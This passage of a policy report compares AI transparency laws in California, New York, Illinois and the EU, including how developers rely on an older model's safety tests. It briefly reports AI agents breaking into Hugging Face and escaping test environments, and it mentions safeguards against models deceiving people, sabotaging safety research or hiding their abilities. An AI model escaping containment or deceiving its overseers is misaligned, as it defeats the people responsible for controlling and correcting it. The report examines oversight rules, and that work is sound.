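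A company can therefore comply without publishing jailbreak scores or tests of flattery. The required report mainly covers risks that can be judged well from a stronger model's results. It leaves out everyday behaviour, which is hard to predict from those results.

### What counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified." A large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so the law doesn't require them to define the term.

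A company's own criterion becomes binding once it is in the framework, because failing to comply with the framework is a violation. This gives companies a reason to write a loose criterion. A developer could adopt one that leaves as much to its own judgement as Google's does, and then release many updates without a report. The law also does not specify which earlier model a developer should compare an update with, so small gains could add up without being reported.

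Another California law applies to new and modified models, but it has no compute threshold, so it covers smaller models. Developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians must post documentation about their training data, and must do so again for each substantial modification. The law does not require them to publish safety information.

### Enforcement and whistleblowers

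Large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a compliant document, fail to report a serious incident, make a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, or fail to follow their own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too have to publish the basic report.

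Developers do not have to publish a model's training compute, so if a company releases a model without a safety report, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company broke the law or the model was below the compute threshold.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe their company has violated the act. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors, so an outside tester who learns of an unpublished assessment cannot rely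 on it.

Large developers must also review their framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. By default, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. The public does not see these summaries.

### What lawmakers removed

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have come closer to covering a release like GPT-4.1. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explained in July 2025, the compute threshold then determined which companies the bill covered, not which models. A company that had trained one model above the threshold would also have had to report on its other foundation models. It could have left some out, but only if its published safety protocol explained how it chose them and why they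 posed no material catastrophic risk.

The July draft also let a developer reuse an earlier report's explanation of why it had decided to deploy a model, if the reasoning had not materially changed.

By September these provisions were gone. In its analysis of 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

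#### The link to the releases of 2025

The official record connects the law only loosely to the 2025 releases. The legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" but named no company. In September, the committee wrote that model cards vary widely in detail, which could make some models look safer than they are, but it did not mention GPT-4.1 or Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

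Its July analysis did cite the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, an example from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request. But the committee used the card to show the value of disclosure, and wanted every large developer to publish thresholds like the one for cyberattacks in Google's card. It did not discuss how late the card was.

Supporters of the bill came closer to linking it to particular model releases. One of its three sponsors was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Thomas Woodside had criticized Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic warned in a letter of support that without the law companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* mentioned GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside the bill,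 but the reporter added them as background.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with no requirement to publish a report on each model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and negotiated amendments that became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments added a transparency report requirement modeled on California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July.

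| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before deployment |
| Power to clarify the rules | The legislature, on a state department's advice | A new state office can make rules | Not a main feature of the act |
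| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 1 January 2028 |

The differences matter most for the undefined phrase "substantially modified." New York also requires large developers to state in their frameworks when a modified model needs new disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But an office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference page for the insurance industry, and could presumably define the phrase for everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only builds on someone else's model through an API is not a frontier developer under the act, so a customer that fine-tunes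 GPT-4.1 would have nothing to report.

Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could find that a company had released a modified model without the report its own framework called for. It is less certain that an auditor could object to the framework's criterion as too loose. Illinois also sets higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026), compared with 15 days in California.

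No federal measure had displaced these laws when Illinois acted. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before Newsom signed it, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), and two states have since followed it closely.

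### Four releases under SB 53

Three of the releases covered earlier came out before SB 53 existed, so the law did not apply to them, but what it would have required still shows how much depends on training compute. The developers have not published training compute for any of the four models below, and MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* noted in 2025 that very few models had reached the compute threshold. The middle column therefore holds only if the model was above that threshold.

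| Release | What SB 53 would require above the line | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Full report by 27 February 2025 | A 31-page system card that day |
| GPT-4.1 | Full report by 14 April 2025 | No card; general safety scores a month later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Full report by 25 March 2025 | A card after 22 days; dangerous-capability results after 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full report by its release in May 2026, with the law in force | A model card that relies mostly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro |

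GPT-4.5 is the most likely of the three 2025 models to have crossed SB 53's compute threshold for frontier models. Nathan Lambert guessed that it took about ten times the compute of GPT-4. If he was right and GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, GPT-4.5 was a frontier model under SB 53. OpenAI's card would then have called it "not a frontier model" even though California law treats it as one. The card would still have met the reporting duty, since it covered the risk tests, the results and the work of outside testers.

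**GPT-4.1** is the hardest model to classify because OpenAI did not disclose its size or how it was trained. If it was a further-trained version of GPT-4o, the compute for both would count. If the total was below the compute threshold, OpenAI would not have had to publish anything. If it was above, OpenAI would have had to publish a report on the first day, because API access counts as deployment. The launch announcement already included much of the basic information, such as the release date and intended uses. But OpenAI never published an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the scores on its Safety Evaluations Hub would not have substituted for one.

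Google could have argued that **Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental** fell under the exception for development and evaluation, because the primary purpose of an experimental release was to collect feedback. That argument would have been difficult once Google had opened the model to everyone with the Gemini app. If the release counted as a deployment, the first card was late and lacked the results that a large developer must summarise. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave late publication of a report as an example of a minor violation, which a company would have 30 days to correct after a warning. The final law has no such grace period, although industry groups asked for 60 days.

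**Gemini 3.5 Flash** is the only one of the four models that SB 53 could cover. Google is a large developer, and a model card can serve as the required report. If the model was above the law's compute threshold, compliance depends on whether the card contained enough information.

### Whether another model's results are enough

SB 53 does not forbid a developer from judging one model by tests of another. The law requires developers to summarize the assessments carried out under their frameworks but sets no minimum amount of testing. In the committee's words, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

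A model card like the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash would therefore probably suffice, because Google described an assessment (a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus new cyber tests) and gave its result. The duty is to report the assessment, whatever its quality. Google would also have to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, even if they weren't involved at all.

However, a bare reference to an older model's card might not count as an assessment of the new model, because the summaries must concern catastrophic risks "from the frontier model" being released. A single sentence saying that another model had passed its tests would be harder to defend than Google's card, which explained why the comparison held. A developer that misrepresented the comparison would also risk breaking the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements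 made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

For models above the threshold, SB 53 would rule out what OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 but probably not what Google did with 3.5 Flash. The developer could no longer argue premise 1, and would have to put premises 2 and 3 in writing on the day of release.

### Strong models below the line

A model trained with less compute is exempt, however capable it is. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation might then be needed. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, Newsom had warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

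The expert group advised using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention, but SB 53 uses it as the final test. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below the threshold, while ordinary models may cross it as companies spend more.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations criticised the size threshold on similar grounds. They argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a highly capable model. They are partly right, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue can release a model above the compute line and report nothing about its dangers. But under a rule based on risk, nobody would know whether the law covered a model until someone had tested it.

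The Department of Technology must weigh this trade-off in its yearly advice, considering whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold gives developers good advance notice, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model exceeds it while companies keep the figures private. Publishing each model's total, or only whether it exceeds the threshold, would fix much of this problem.

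### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a model that had a safety report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high risk in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

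OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify this in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

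The case depends on whether OpenAI explained its framework or changed it. A company may change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. OpenAI complied if its reading was the original meaning; otherwise, the older wording still bound the company on release day. The good-faith exemption would not obviously help, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. Ambiguous wording makes a violation harder to prove, which again makes vague frameworks safer for developers.

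The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It had not announced an investigation when the article appeared on 10 February.

Officials elsewhere have relied on broader laws. On 4 August 2026 a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. They said OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The letter concerned OpenAI's control of its models during testing. A transparency report would not have covered that stage, because it is due only at deployment.

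## How the EU code treats "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union sets conditions for relying on another model's tests, whereas California makes a developer describe its risk assessment but sets no such conditions. The EU's conditions are in an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that meets the conditions "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its developer can skip some of the chapter's duties.

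### Which models the rules cover

The chapter applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such capabilities. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so if a small model is trained on a larger model's output, the compute used to produce that output counts.

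A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. It can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. This argument is the EU's equivalent of saying "not a frontier model", but a developer has to do much more than OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, which should send benchmark results and cannot cite its safeguards as a reason. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

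The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a developer would not be exempt just because it had a stronger model of its own. The bar for exemption rises as the industry advances. A model like GPT-4.1 could be exempted if it had fallen far enough behind, but only after the Commission had seen the evidence and agreed. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

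### A new model or a new version

The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that further work by the original developer never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

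The EU therefore requires a developer to keep one assessment up to date, and doesn't need a test like California's "substantially modified" to decide when the developer's own update is new. Under the code, the developer must revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computation per answer, so a mode like Deep Think could require a revision even though the underlying model is the same. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But the developer still decides initially what is material.

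The guidelines are less clear about small models distilled from larger ones. The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another, but gives no separate rule for it. A Flash model could be a version of a Pro model or a new model, depending on whether it had its own large pre-training run.

### The conditions

A developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify as similarly safe or safer for one risk but not for another. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The comparison is between single versions of models, although elsewhere in the code "model" usually covers all the versions that contribute to a risk.

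#### What the reference model must have been through

The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) has received its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

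The code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models to compare a new model with them. To use another developer's model for the comparison, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including that model's parameters. This rules out most comparisons with a rival's model, which a moving White House threshold would in effect have allowed.

The exception for older models is generous. OpenAI could use GPT-4.1 as a reference model because it was on the market three months before the code came out, even though OpenAI never published dangerous-capability results for it. The drafters may have had little choice, because no model could have had a report under the code before it existed. The exception matters less each year. A new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is unlikely to bring new severe risks, and people have used the older models for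 long enough to reveal some problems.

The first condition also seems to prevent drift from building up over many small updates. A model that skipped parts of the full assessment because it was "similarly safe" has arguably not completed that assessment, so it could not serve as the reference for the next model, though the code does not state this outright. Google's Flash models would fit this reading, since Google used 3.1 Pro as the reference for both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, rather than comparing 3.6 Flash with 3.5 Flash.

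#### What the developer must compare

The new model must also meet three conditions, which correspond roughly to premises 2 and 3.

**Scenarios.** The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.

The new model must score no higher than the reference model on all relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

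There must be no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the developer could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

The benchmark condition is stricter than Google's rule, because a single higher score on a relevant test is enough to raise the question of whether a model is "similarly safe or safer". The exception for minor gains makes it much less strict. The developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model, but the code gives no figure for this margin or for what counts as a negligible or minor gain.

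The third condition covers differences that a capability comparison misses, such as a weaker model being easier to jailbreak. Its weakness is that it applies only to known differences, and a developer that has not tested a model's tendencies may not know of any. However, the code requires the developer to evaluate the new model's capabilities and tendencies, which should expose the larger differences.

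#### If the finding no longer holds

A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or to complete all the work it had skipped. Google released five main Flash models in about nine months, so a model like these could be near the end of its commercial life by that deadline.

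### The Model Report and the lighter duties

Every signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. Making a model available through an API counts as placing it on the market, whether or not customers pay, so a public release labelled "experimental" would probably count too. If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim one without delay.

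The report covers much more than a typical model card. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also give all relevant test results, explain how it ran the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. If it relies on a reference model, it must also explain how both models meet the code's conditions for doing so. That explanation can wait for the full report, because the interim report only has to give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

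"Similarly safe or safer" status does not remove the duty to report. It lightens four others:

| Duty | For most models in scope | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Required for each systemic risk, unless the developer cannot find qualified testers | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent testers after release | Required, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
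| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models if they have changed | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Public summary of the report | Required if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer's own tests are not on this list. The developer must still complete a full assessment before release, although it doesn't have to repeat earlier work on the same model that is still appropriate. It can probably reuse much of that work for a new version of a tested model. It would have less to reuse for a model from a separate pre-training run and, on a strict reading, would need to run state-of-the-art tests on that model for all four risks.

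The exemption therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. This has a practical justification, because qualified testers are scarce and the Commission accepts that the field is still developing. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash about 14 business days after 3.7 Flash. Developers that update their models this quickly would struggle to fit in independent tests of each one. But if a developer chooses a poor reference model, the AI Office has to find the mistake from the developer's own report, without the help of an outside tester.

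### What the public gets

The AI Office treats the Model Report as confidential, and the public has no right to see it. For models that do not qualify as similarly safe, signatories promise to publish a high-level summary of the results and safeguards, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information. For a similarly safe model, they do not have to publish the summary. A separate part of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but it contains no safety results.

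The EU has accepted much of the case for leaving out a public report, provided the regulator gets a detailed one. California requires less detail but makes the developer publish it. California's law would still require a public report for a model above both thresholds. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls below California's threshold, so if it also qualified as similarly safe in the EU, its developer could release it without publishing any safety results.

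### Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro

Google signed the code, and its argument that Gemini 3.5 Flash made no material gain over 3.1 Pro in dangerous areas resembles the "similarly safe or safer" rule. The public cannot tell whether Google claimed the exemption with the AI Office, because any such claim would be in a confidential report. The rule's conditions can still be used to test Google's argument.

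| Condition | Can a reader check it from public documents? |
|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash is above the 10^25 threshold | No, because Google has not published its training compute |
| 3.1 Pro completed a full assessment with an acceptable result | Partly: its model card reports tests in every area and no CCL reached |
| The AI Office has the report on 3.1 Pro | No |
| Google knows 3.1 Pro well enough | Yes, because Google built it |
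| No materially different risk scenario | No, because Google published no comparison of scenarios |
| No higher score on relevant benchmarks | Partly: general scores are public, but most tests for severe harm are not |
| No known difference that raises the risk | Partly |
| A wide enough safety margin | No |

Google released 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so the exception for older models doesn't apply. 3.1 Pro qualifies as a reference model only if it completed the full assessment under the code and the AI Office has its report. The February card makes it plausible that 3.1 Pro completed the assessment. The model had crossed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, but that would not disqualify it, since Google judged the risk acceptable and the code doesn't require a reference model to be far from a dangerous level of risk.

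The code lists speed, scale and number of users, as well as capability, among the possible sources of systemic risk. Google would therefore need to show that a faster and cheaper model than 3.1 Pro does not create a materially different risk scenario. It may have done so privately.

**Benchmarks.** The result depends on the risk:

- For weapons, the public evidence mildly favours Google, since 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold and beat 3.5 Flash on hard academic questions. Neither fact is a direct comparison of the two models' knowledge of weapons.
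- For manipulation, Google published no scores for 3.5 Flash, so a reader cannot judge.
- For cyberattacks, 3.5 Flash did better on a related skill, command-line programming. Google's finding that it was below the cyber CCL doesn't settle the matter, because a model can be below a CCL and still exceed its reference.
- For loss of control, which includes models that improve AI systems on their own, 3.5 Flash's 7-point lead on machine-learning engineering is hard to describe as a negligible margin of error.

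Google could reasonably reply that general benchmarks are not relevant here, or that the gains were too small to raise the risk. But Google would need scores from dangerous-capability tests of 3.5 Flash to support either reply, and it published none.

The two models may also differ in how they respond to misuse or whether they deceive users. Google reported no test of deception on 3.5 Flash, so readers can't tell whether it found no difference or didn't look for one.

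On the public evidence, 3.5 Flash has a plausible claim to the exemption for weapons, an unproven one for manipulation, and a weak one for cyberattacks and loss of control. If it did not qualify for the last two, Google would have needed independent testers for both. If 3.1 Pro ever lost its status, Google could try to replace it with 3.7 Flash, because Google had tested that model directly. But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for weapons, so Google would also have to show that the safeguards on 3.5 Flash were strong enough.

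### Signatories, older models and enforcement

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show how they do so, and the Commission expects to send them more requests for information.

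The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies throughout a model's life, so it may also apply to new versions from the same pre-training run. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the duties began, but it might count as an older model because it is an update to Opus 4.

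The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission began by requesting information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

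According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. A signatory that used no outside testers for a new model would need to show that it could not find qualified testers or that the model was similarly safe.

The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped their test environments. In early November it sent both companies further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or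 January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

### Criticism and support

The drafters defended the principle behind the exemption in the code's opening recitals, writing that risk assessment should be proportionate and that companies "need not duplicate assessments" that are still appropriate. Developers had argued for short reports on much the same grounds. METR (2025) included a section on "similarly safe or safer models" in an example safety framework that companies can copy, but cautioned that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

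The main criticism is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made this argument in an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The criticism is general, but it applies strongly to the exemption because the developer picks the reference model, chooses the benchmarks and decides which gains are minor. The AI Office can ask for more samples or run its own evaluation, but it first needs the staff to notice a weak comparison.

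In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, some of the code's drafters warned that the 10^25 compute threshold might soon fit the Act's definition poorly. They said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. If many more models cross the threshold, more developers will want the exemption, which will help large companies most because they already have tested models to compare with. A newcomer with a single model has no reference model, so it would have to complete every step or persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced.
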